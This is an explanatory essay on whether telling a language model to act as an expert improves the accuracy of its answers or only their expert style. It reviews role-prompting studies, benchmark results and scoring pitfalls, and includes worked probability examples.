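# Whether prompting a model to act as an expert produces expertise or only its style

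## What an expert prompt is, and what counts as expertise

A role prompt tells a language model who to be while it answers, such as a lawyer, a patient teacher or a grumpy copy editor. An expert prompt is a role prompt that assigns expertise in a field, for example "You are a cardiologist". People write expert prompts to get better answers, and the companies that make the models recommend roles in their own guides. It is hard to say whether the practice works, partly because "better" can mean that an answer is more correct or that it reads more like an expert wrote it.

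### How a model comes to answer in a role

A language model continues text. Software splits a passage into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns developers in its prompting guide. If someone asks a question once with a role and once without, any difference between the answers may be due to chance.

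The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous number of documents, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that good prediction takes more than memorizing phrases. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model must have learned the method of long multiplication. To continue a forum thread, it must have learned how different people write and what they want. Some of those people are wrong, and because pre-training rewards the most likely continuation, the model also learns to continue a confused writer's text with more confusion.

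Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used for tasks such as mathematics and programming, they reward correct results. A person comparing two replies may well prefer the one that sounds more thorough, even if only the other is correct.

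According to Marks and colleagues, the model is still continuing a document even after all this. The document is now a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model supplies the assistant's lines. A role prompt is a sentence near the top of that dialogue that changes what is likely to follow. "You are a cardiologist" makes the phrase "ejection fraction" more probable, but it may or may not make a correct diagnosis more probable.

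The sentence can go in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a developer writes and the model receives before the conversation, or in the user message, which is whatever the person types. OpenAI calls a developer's instructions "developer messages" and gives them priority over user messages. It suggests opening them with a part called "Identity", which covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals, and one of its sample prompts begins "You are a world class web developer". Google Cloud defines a persona, or role, as who or what the model is acting as. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, puts its sample role ("You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python") in the system prompt and a question about sorting a list in the user message.

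Anthropic has changed how it describes the benefits of giving Claude a role. In an older, undated guide, it listed "Enhanced accuracy" ahead of "Tailored tone" and told developers that the right role could turn Claude into a "virtual domain expert". One copy of that guide, in which Anthropic also wrote that a role could "dramatically improve" performance, has sample code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In the current guide's passage on roles, Anthropic writes that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and no longer mentions accuracy.

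The older guide's main illustration is a software contract. With no role, Claude concludes that the agreement "seems standard". With the role of General Counsel at a Fortune 500 technology company, it lists critical issues and advises against signing. The second answer looks far more like a lawyer's, but the second request also adds that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion. The answers also contradict each other, because in one the company keeps ownership of its modifications and in the other the vendor gains joint ownership of them. Anthropic printed a placeholder instead of the contract, so readers can't check which answer is right.

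A fair test of an expert role needs a baseline in which the same model answers the same question with no role or with only a neutral instruction. It also helps to compare a matched role, which is an expert in the question's field, with a mismatched role, which is an expert in another field. If a cardiologist role and a tax lawyer role improve the answer to a question about hearts by the same amount, the medical part of the prompt did not contribute to the improvement.

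### What expertise lets a person do

"Expert" can refer to a title, a way of talking or a set of abilities. People who need an answer mostly want the abilities, so it makes sense to define expertise by what a person can do. An expert can identify the principle that decides a problem, even when the case changes. She is right more often than other people and can tell when a question lies beyond her knowledge.

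Domain reasoning means using a field's principles to reach an answer, including when a problem's wording or details change. Expert style consists of surface features such as terminology, structure, caveats and a confident tone. Human experts tend to have both, so in people the style is a rough but usable sign of the reasoning.

The classic evidence that experts look for the underlying principle comes from physics. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems on cards to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Everyone sorted the cards by how they would solve the problems, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the experts, 8.6 for the novices). The novices made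 piles such as blocks on inclined planes and "rotational things", while the experts grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. The experts also took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

In a second study, Chi and colleagues designed problems whose appearance conflicted with the principle needed to solve them. Some problems had the same objects but needed different laws, and one pair was identical except for the question at the end. Two others were worded in terms of energy, although the main principle in each was conservation of momentum. One novice put both under "Conservation of Energy". He had the physics wrong, but an expert might use the same label, so anyone who heard only the label might have taken him for an expert.

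The researchers also asked two experts and two novices to talk for three minutes about each of 20 types of problem. On inclined planes, one novice listed the angle of the slope, the mass of the block, and the coefficients of static and kinetic friction, but he mostly lacked rules for what to do next. One expert's account could easily be turned into conditional instructions, such as using conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth and including the work done by friction if it is not. Experts rely on conditions like these when the details of a case change.

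There were few participants, and the contrast is less clean than it sounds. Two of the eight experts made a pile for springs. In the second study, a graduate student put four problems under a different law from the one the researchers intended, and a fourth-year undergraduate sorted partly by principle and partly by object. The study was still very influential. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) reports that other researchers had cited it more than 3,000 times and used its method in fields as distant as clinical psychology and wine tasting.

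The 1981 study's replication record is weaker. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) calls the method "notoriously difficult to replicate". In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each, and they describe sorting by principle as one of several proxies for expertise in problem solving. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, they compared their results directly with the original findings and reported a contrast, though they had only seven of the original problems. So the 1981 study better supports a definition of expertise as seeing which law applies than any firm claim about how beginners in general sort cards.

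### A test for a disease

A constructed example shows how independent style and reasoning can be. One person in a hundred has a disease. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 9% of those who do not (its false-positive rate). How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

Suppose one model replies: "About 9%. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have it, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive too. That makes 9 out of 98." Suppose another replies: "Given the assay's 90% sensitivity, a positive result confers a post-test probability of approximately 90%. Confirmatory testing and correlation with the clinical presentation are advisable before initiating treatment."

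The plain reply is right. Written out as probabilities, the calculation is:

P(disease given positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The technical reply confuses the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result, and its answer is off by a factor of about ten. Its terms are real, and its caveat about getting a second test is sensible but doesn't correct the error.

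The answer depends on how common the disease is, and altered versions of the problem expose a method that ignores this. If 50% of people have the disease, the correct answer is 91%, so the faulty method, which still gives 90%, looks correct. If the question doesn't state how common the disease is, the right reply is that the chance can't be worked out, but the faulty method still gives 90%.

Trained people make this mistake too. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) reports giving 160 gynaecologists the same numbers, in a question about mammography and breast cancer, at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them answered 80% to 90%. A medical title therefore does not guarantee the right figure, and a model that perfectly imitated the typical doctor in that session would get it wrong.

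Gigerenzer then taught the doctors to restate the percentages as counts of people, as the plain reply does, and by the end 87% could do the calculation. He notes that even ten-year-olds can solve such problems when they get counts, which suggests that the counts let the doctors use arithmetic they already knew.

### Ability, use and appearance

The same puzzle arises with models. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation. (In risk assessment, "expert elicitation" instead means collecting estimates from experts.) Arguments about expert prompts often fail to separate whether the model has the ability, whether the role makes it use that ability more, and whether the answer merely looks more expert.

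In the disease test example, a model has the ability if some fair way of asking, such as giving it counts or letting it write out its working, reliably produces 9%, and produces the right figure again when the numbers change. If no fair way of asking does that, the model has no ability for a role to draw out, although the role can still put "post-test probability" into the reply. To test whether a role makes the model use the ability more, researchers can compare the share of right answers with the role and at baseline, over many questions and repeated runs. Testing the effect of appearance requires a different experiment, in which readers compare plain and expert-sounding answers that are equally correct (or equally wrong) and report which they trust. Almost any combination of results is possible; for example, a role might improve both accuracy and polish, or only polish.

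Researchers mostly measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One correct answer proves little, because the faulty method also gives the right answer on the 50% version of the disease test. A high score on a whole benchmark is limited evidence too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," in which results on such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks.

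Many of the jobs for which people want an expert, such as reviewing a contract, have no single right answer to check against. For these, researchers often use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, which is cheap and fast. But a grader that has not worked through the problem itself may have to judge mostly by the wording, which is what a role most obviously changes.

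Calibration is the match between how confident an answerer is and how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers can use calibration to measure whether an answerer can tell where its knowledge ends, which they can't do from a cautious tone. In the disease test, the answer is 9%, and the answerer's confidence in that figure is a separate number. The technical reply would be wrong whether it came with 99% confidence or 50%, but the reader would at least have some warning at 50%.

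People hold roughly three views about expert prompts. One is that a role gets the model to use knowledge it has but would otherwise leave unused. Another is that a role changes the style of the answer and may make it less accurate. The third is that models imitate expert writing with or without a role, so deleting "You are an expert" from a prompt does not stop the imitation.

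## The case that a role draws out knowledge the model already has

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, gave ChatGPT a word problem in which Xavier, who is 4 feet tall, grows 3 inches and Cole grows from 50 inches to 52. ChatGPT had to find the difference between their new heights. With no role, it added 4 feet and 3 inches to get "7 inches" and answered 45. With the role of an excellent math teacher, it converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and gave the right answer, 1 inch.

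The role doesn't mention feet or inches. ChatGPT already had the conversion but used it only under the second prompt, which is what people mean by an expert prompt drawing out knowledge. But almost any change of wording can change a model's answer, so a single word problem can't show that the role was responsible. The case for this view rests on a theory of why roles should help and on several studies that report gains.

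### Guessing who is writing

Jacob Andreas set out the theory in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). The documents in a model's training text have many authors with different knowledge and goals, and are rarely labelled with their author's competence. A model therefore predicts the next word better if it can infer from the preceding words what kind of author wrote them. For example, a correct dosage is more likely to come next in a post about headaches that has cited dosages and trial results than in one that has recommended crystals. Andreas argues that models come to represent an author's beliefs and goals in this limited sense, without being given labels for them. Researchers can look for such representations directly, as they have for players' skill in models trained on chess games.

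Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a part, partly to discourage people from treating it as a person. On their account, many characters remain possible at any point in a conversation, and each new line makes some of them less likely. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Unlike a person who plays fairly, a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object hasn't picked one. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. An expert prompt, in these terms, makes characters who wouldn't know the answer less likely. Marks and colleagues similarly picture the assistant as a character in a document.

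### What the theory implies in numbers

The theory gives a formula for how often a model answers correctly:

P(correct given prompt) = the sum, over all author types, of P(type given prompt) × P(correct given type)

Take just two types, with invented numbers. Experts answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time and everyone else 50% of the time. If the prompt implies a 20% chance that an expert is writing, the model's accuracy is:

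0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.58

If a role raises that chance to 80%, the result is:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82

Accuracy has risen from 58% to 82%, although the model has learned nothing new. Even a stronger role couldn't raise it above 90%, because that is the accuracy of the best authors in the example.

Now suppose that post-training has already raised the default chance that the model answers as an expert to 95%. Accuracy with no role is then 88%. A role that raises the chance to 98% brings accuracy to 89.2%, a gain of 1.2 points. The theory therefore allows a large gain in one model and a barely measurable one in another, depending on how high post-training has already raised the default chance.

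This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can explain a null result by saying the default was already high. A role that suggests incompetence is a better test. It should lower accuracy a lot, even in a model with a high default, because accuracy has plenty of room to fall. In the example, a prompt that moved the chance of an expert from 95% to 20% would lower accuracy by 30 points.

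### Whether the label is evidence of an expert

The theory's weakest step is the assumption that the words "You are an expert" make it more likely that an expert is writing. Cardiologists writing for other cardiologists usually show their expertise through what they write rather than announcing it at the start. Phrases that call someone an expert also appear in advertisements, novels, flattery and posts by people trying to win an argument.

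The role's effect depends on how many times more often the phrase comes before expert writing than before other writing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds. A 20% chance of an expert is odds of 1 to 4, so reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, takes a ratio of 16. If the phrase is equally common before both, the ratio is 1 and accuracy stays at 58%. If it is half as common before expert writing, the chance of an expert falls to about 11% and the role lowers accuracy to about 54%.

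A good reply in defense of the theory is that post-training can give the phrase a meaning it lacks on the web. If developers train a model on conversations in which a line such as "You are a cardiologist" comes before excellent answers about hearts, the line becomes evidence of excellent answers. But then the role works because the developers taught the model to respond to it, so how well it works will depend on the developer and the model. The reply also suggests that a user might do as well by asking the question in precise technical terms, since real experts use those terms in their writing.

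### When the model can only pick a letter

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested roles on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. They asked Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" For a question in high school computer science, the persona could be a high school computer science expert, an expert in another scientific or technical subject, or an expert in a more distant subject, such as one in the humanities. The model answered more accurately as an expert from the question's own broad field than as an expert from another field.

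The researchers recorded whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability immediately after the question, without letting it write out an answer. The difference therefore can't come from longer answers or more careful working, which are the main rival explanations for gains in later studies.

The main comparison, though, is between one role and another. Its result would be the same whether a matched role raised accuracy or a mismatched role lowered it, and only the first would give people a reason to write expert prompts.

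Another of their experiments fits the idea that a role can select a less able author. Vicuna played a simple gambling game, choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown average payoffs, while impersonating people of different ages. Its rewards rose with the persona's age from 2 to 20 and then levelled off.

In a third experiment, models wrote descriptions of birds and cars, and an image-recognition system used the descriptions to identify pictures. Descriptions written in the role of a bird expert worked better for birds than those written in the role of a car expert. But a model in the role of a man also described cars better than one in the role of a woman. This is consistent with author inference. The drawback is that a role evokes whatever the training text associates with it, which may include stereotypes about who knows what.

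### Knowledge or working

Kong and colleagues' larger test used twelve sets of reasoning problems and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They set up the role in a short dialogue before asking each question. The user told the model what role to play, and the model accepted in a message that the researchers had selected from several samples. The model was more accurate with the role than without it on ten of the twelve sets and about equally accurate on the other two, where its accuracy without the role was already above 97%.

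The obvious rival explanation is that the role gets the model to write out its steps. Kong and colleagues checked this by also running the questions with no role and the sentence "Let's think step by step". Some of their results, in percent correct:

| Task | No role | Step-by-step sentence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
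| Tracking objects that people swap | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, five options) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K (grade school math) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

The largest gains are in the first three rows, on tasks where ChatGPT did not write out its steps unless something prompted it to. On two of those tasks, the step-by-step sentence worked better than the role. The coin task's prompt gave the model the role of a coin that always knows which side is up, rather than an expert. Since coins don't write text, it is hard to see what kind of author the model could have inferred from that role. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role is an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning.

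The trigger explanation works less well for the algebra and SVAMP rows. ChatGPT already wrote out its steps there with no role, and the step-by-step sentence barely helped, but the role added 8 to 10 points. Some of that gain probably came from tuning the prompt. Accuracy on AQuA-RAT was 57.1% with only "you are a math teacher" and 63.8% after the researchers added praise, a student and a cheerful reply. AQuA-RAT's test set has 254 questions, so the plain role's advantage over no role was about nine questions. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and took the most common one, the fully tuned role's lead over the step-by-step sentence shrank from 9.9 points to 3.1.

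Other roles also helped with the algebra. A police officer and a farmer both scored 59.8%, compared with 53.5% for no role, a gain more than half as large as the math teacher's. Any friendly, competent-sounding character may make a careful answer more likely. Roles that described bad students lowered accuracy, as the theory requires. A "math rookie" scored 45.3% and a "careless student" 51.6%. But the researchers had told the model outright that these characters make mistakes, so it may have been following an instruction to get things wrong.

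### Preferred answers and correct ones

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the method that did the most to spread expert prompts, gives each question its own expert. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 three examples of an instruction paired with a description of the ideal person to carry it out, and had it write such a description for each of 52,000 instructions. GPT-3.5 then answered each instruction in that role. For 500 randomly chosen instructions, GPT-4 compared this answer with the one GPT-3.5 gave with no role. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time.

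Xu and colleagues didn't measure separately whether the preferred answers were more correct. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108, which the researchers took as a possible sign of thoroughness. In their example, the model is told to describe the structure of an atom. Both answers cover the basics, and the expert one adds isotopes and the strong nuclear force. However, the role description had already mentioned the nucleus, protons, neutrons, electron shells and the strong nuclear force, so the model was working from something close to an outline. Such a description might be a good way to get a fuller answer, but the title "physicist" may not have contributed much to it.

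In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (June 2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested whether expert roles improve accuracy. Because many benchmark questions contain errors, they checked 750 by hand, 150 from each of five benchmarks. They then put the questions to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with and without an expert role. The average gain was 1%, and a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in five if roles had no effect (p = .21). Zheng and colleagues also found no overall improvement in a larger test of personas.

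This was a loose replication, with different questions, newer models and a different measure, so it doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' finding about what GPT-4 preferred. It does weaken the inference from that preference to a claim about accuracy. Supporters of the theory can point out that a 1% gain is about what the worked example gives for a model with high default accuracy. The data can't settle this, because the reported average and p-value are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of perhaps three points. Reliably detecting a rise from 88% to 89.2% would require about 11,000 answers in each condition, assuming the answers are independent.

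Vaugrante and colleagues also tested the step-by-step sentence and found that its average effect was zero. They note that the latest models seemed to work in steps without being asked, although the result also held for GPT-3.5. If Kong and colleagues were right that roles help mainly by getting a model to work in steps, roles should have stopped helping at about the same time as the sentence did. The small gain from expert roles is consistent with that.

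*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result from running Xu and colleagues' method on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. With ChatGPT, true answers rose from 68% with no role to 81% with a generated expert, compared with 70% for a step-by-step prompt. With the open model Mistral 7B, they rose from 76% to 80%.

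Author inference should matter most on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, because the typical author repeats myths that an expert wouldn't. But a language model scored the answers, and TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal answer as truthful, so a role that made the model more guarded could raise the score without drawing out any knowledge. Do and colleagues got mixed results on a separate test of invented names and facts. With ChatGPT, the expert role lowered the error rate from 7.0% to 5.6% when the prompt was factually correct but raised it from 12.9% to 15.7% when the prompt contained a falsehood.

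Developers' advice has changed over the same period. In 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues wrote that model documentation recommended expert roles for accuracy, but Anthropic's current advice on roles no longer mentions that benefit. If models now answer well without a role, that would be one reason for the change. Xu and colleagues' work shows how training can improve a model's default answers. They trained a small open model, ExpertLLaMA, on their expert-role answers so that it would respond to plain instructions in the same way.

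### The 44-point gain

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that a role prompt raised one model's score on the AQuA-RAT benchmark by 44 percentage points. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. Five were OpenAI models, the newest from April 2025, and the rest were small open models. Their prompt told the model it was an expert, such as a mathematician, and asked it to use that expertise to work in steps before answering. They compared this with the bare question and with the question plus "Let's think step by step". The role prompt beat both baselines in about two-thirds of the model-benchmark pairs. They left out models trained to reason at length by default, such as OpenAI's o-series.

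Some of the swings are very large, and in both directions (figures are percent correct):

| Model and benchmark | No role | Step-by-step sentence | Role, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12b, AQuA-RAT | 20.9 | 23.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma3-12b, GSM8K | 86.2 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| Gemma3-12b, OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 32.8 | 51.4 |
| Phi4-14b, OpenBookQA | 73.2 | 64.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, AQuA-RAT | 83.1 | 85.0 | 86.2 |

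The 44-point gain in the first row is on AQuA-RAT, whose questions have five options, so a model that guessed would get about 20%. Gemma3-12b gets 86% on GSM8K's word problems, so it isn't plausible that it can only guess at algebra. But the scoring program has to find a letter in AQuA-RAT replies and a number in GSM8K replies. Khan and colleagues say it looks for a cue such as "The answer is" and, if it finds none, scans the reply for something in the right format, such as a capital letter from A to E. This scan could easily pick up a letter from the middle of the working. In their sample replies, Gemma3-12b ends with "The final answer is" when it has no role and "The correct answer is" when it has one. So the role may have changed how often the program could read the answer more than how often the answer was right. Where the model had to give a number, the role added only about one point.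 This explanation is still an inference from the scores, because Khan and colleagues did no detailed error analysis.

The losses on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option elementary science questions, probably have a similar cause. Gemma2-9b scored 88.6% with neither a role nor a request for steps, and 88.8% with only a role. It scored 47.6% with only the step-by-step sentence and 36.8% with both. The role alone made almost no difference, and accuracy collapsed when the answers got longer. Khan and colleagues suspect the step-by-step wording and suggest that models may overthink intuitive questions, but misread answer letters would produce the same pattern.

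Phi4's fall from 73% to 40% is partly a reporting problem. Khan and colleagues say they report the best role and placement for each model, but their full results include a higher score for Phi4, 52.6%, as a polymath with role wording both before and after the question. The same role placed only before the question scored 6.8%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the scoring program most likely failed to find an answer in most of those replies.

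The way the researchers chose roles is also a problem. For GPT-4.1-mini they tried eight roles in three positions, 24 prompts in all, and reported the best. Trying that many prompts on the same questions and keeping the best will usually produce an apparent gain. On AQuA-RAT the best prompt beat the step-by-step baseline by three questions out of 254. Only three of the 24 prompts beat that baseline, and the average across all 24, 81.5%, was below both baselines. For GPT-4.1-nano, only one of the 24 prompts beat the bare question, and it assigned the role of a physician. When GPT-4.1 chose its own role for the algebra questions, it picked mathematics educator and scored 68.5%, about 12 points below its result with no role.

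GPT-4o-mini is the main exception among the models for which Khan and colleagues tried every role. Twenty of its 24 prompts beat both baselines on AQuA-RAT, and the average gain over the better baseline was about 4 points, so selection can't explain all of the gain. Knowledge of mathematics doesn't seem to explain it either, because the mathematician was the weakest of the eight roles and the literacy specialist was the strongest.

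Khan and colleagues also ran the test that could most easily refute the theory. They took the best prompt for each of six models on three of the benchmarks and replaced "expert" with "amateur". Accuracy fell every time, and they conclude that cues of expertise guide a model toward factual reasoning. But any rewording of a prompt that won partly by luck will tend to score worse. Deleting "expert" lowered most scores too, and so did replacing it with "top", which doesn't suggest incompetence. Most of the falls were also small. On AQuA-RAT they ranged from 0.4% to 5.8%, and three of the six models still did better as amateurs than with either baseline. GPT-4.1-nano, as an amateur physician, got nearly 78% of the algebra questions right, compared with 76% when it had no role. If the label strongly affected the model's prediction of who was writing, "amateur" should have lowered accuracy far more.

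The most consistent support for the theory in Khan and colleagues' results is a gain much smaller than 44 points. They also gave the same six models a role without asking them to work in steps. On TriviaQA, where answers are short phrases and there is no letter to misread, all six scored higher with the role than with the question alone, by 0.8 to 4.5 points and by 2 on average. However, the researchers had picked these prompts for doing well. Even if the 2-point gain is taken at face value, it corresponds in the worked example to a rise of only 5 points in the chance that an expert is writing.

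## The case that a role changes the manner and can cost accuracy

The sentence "You are a cardiologist" contains no facts about hearts. A model learned whatever it gets right in that role during training, and post-training has already pushed it toward correct answers with or without a role. On this view, a role is an instruction about register and format, much like "Answer in French". *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) similarly concludes that expert roles mostly reshape a model's responses and do little for its overall capability.

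People who hold this view may claim only that a role doesn't improve accuracy, or they may make the stronger claim that it reduces accuracy. A test that finds no improvement supports the weaker claim only if it was large enough to detect one. Supporting the stronger claim requires a measured drop in accuracy and some reason to attribute the drop to the role rather than to the extra text or the scoring.

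### 162 roles on 2,410 questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested the weaker claim on a large scale in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023). In the revised version (2024), they tried 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering 26 subjects in fields such as law, medicine, mathematics and economics. The roles were 112 occupations, including lawyer, physicist, janitor and "Medical Diagnostic AI", and 50 relationships, such as mother, boss and stranger.

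Each role appeared in four wordings. Two assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer" and "Imagine you are a lawyer"), and two described the listener ("You are talking to a lawyer" and "Imagine you are talking to a lawyer"). The baseline was the question with no role. The researchers asked for only the number of the chosen option, so a role couldn't help by getting the model to write out its steps.

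They used nine open models from four families, ranging in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The main results cover six of the models, and the other three helped to test whether sensitivity to roles depends on size.

No role significantly improved accuracy over prompts with no role. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy, as the ecologist role did for Mistral-7B. The six models gave about 14,000 answers with no role, so by a rough calculation a role would have had to raise accuracy by about one percentage point for the gain to be detectable. A smaller gain could have been missed, but few people would rewrite their prompts for it.

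The result counts against the theory that a role changes the model's guess about who is writing. If that theory were right, playing a janitor or a "mommy" should have made a model worse at college physics. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

Matched roles had a small advantage over mismatched ones. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at 0.004, or about one more correct answer in every 250 questions. The effect is statistically significant but, like Salewski and colleagues' result, it doesn't show that a matched role is better than no role.

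In an interview with The Markup (2024) about the first version of the study, Jiaxin Pei said the team had expected models playing engineers to do better on engineering questions. His co-author David Jurgens also tried to explain why models did better when they played a doctor than when they were talking to one. In the revised version, which used newer models, prompts that described a listener did slightly better than those that assigned a role. Because this effect changed direction between versions, it is a poor guide to writing prompts.

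Zheng and colleagues tested only short labels on one benchmark, and they included no closed models such as GPT-4. Their multiple-choice test can't show whether a role would help with a task like reviewing a contract, which needs a long answer that draws on many facts at once.

### Choosing the best role after the fact

Zheng and colleagues also found a result that seems to favor roles. When they chose for each question a role under which the model answered correctly, where one existed, accuracy rose well above the baseline. Because they used the correct answers to choose the roles, this doesn't show that each question had a right expert for the user to find.

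But the gain could come from selection alone, as some of the gains in Khan and colleagues' study probably did. Suppose a model always answers 65% of questions correctly, always gets 25% wrong, and answers the other 10% at random, with an even chance of being right. Under any role, its expected accuracy is:

0.65 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.70

Now suppose that someone with the answer key picks the best role for each question. With *n* roles, the chance that at least one is right on a random question is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. That is already 97% with five roles, and with 162 it is almost exactly 100%. The accuracy of the best role per question is therefore about:

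0.65 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.75

The score has gone up by five points, although no role in the example adds any knowledge. Using 162 harmless rewordings of the question instead of the roles would produce the same gain.

A user doesn't have the answer key, so they would need to choose the right role in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to do this. One was to choose the role whose wording was most similar to the question. Another was to train a classifier to identify the question's field, which it did correctly 78% of the time, and then choose the role from that field that had done best on other questions. A third was to train a classifier to predict directly which roles would succeed.

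Most of these methods were only marginally better than choosing a role at random, and on the Qwen model they were worse. If a question needed a chemist's knowledge, the classifiers should have been able to learn that the chemist role works on similar questions. Their failure suggests that much of the difference between roles is luck, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the effects may be largely unpredictable.

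In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) had a model choose a suitable role for each question and compared its answers with and without that role. On the algebra benchmark AQuA-RAT, the role changed 15.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.78% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only about two points even though almost 30% of the outcomes changed. On a coin-tracking task, the role corrected 4% of the answers and changed 18% from right to wrong.

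Some of the spoiled answers would also change if the model answered twice with no role, so they don't directly measure harm. The averages over repeated runs are more informative, and they differ by model. With a role, the small open model Llama 3 8B did worse on seven of twelve benchmarks, by at most about three points. GPT-4's averages rose, but by far the largest gain, from 19.8% to 92.8%, was on joining the last letters of words. Kong and colleagues had found that on this kind of task, a role mainly prompts a model to write out its steps.

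Kim and colleagues suggest prompting the model both with and without a role and having a model grader choose between the answers. On AQuA-RAT, GPT-4 scored 76.9% this way, compared with 74.8% with the role alone and 68.2% without a role. This method also beat a vote among several answers from either prompt alone, so at least some of the gain came from using two different prompts and a grader that could often pick the better answer.

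### A drop on a knowledge test

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) provide the best support for the stronger claim, that a role can reduce accuracy, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested six open models, five of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their twelve roles were eight experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer, and four general characters, such as a critic and a safety monitor. Each role came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to a description of about 150 tokens.

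On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the long description. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B alone rather than an average of the six models. The test has 14,042 questions, so even the smaller drop means about 500 fewer correct answers, far more than chance would explain.

Hu and colleagues' fuller results cover five models. In the table, "No role" means the model kept its default system prompt, if it had one. All figures are the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly.

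| Model | No role | Empty system prompt | Matched role | Average of all twelve roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | not reported | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Accuracy fell for every model, and with a matched role, the drop ranged from about 1 to 22 points. The size of the drop depends on the model, so the 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B isn't a general estimate of how much a role lowers accuracy.

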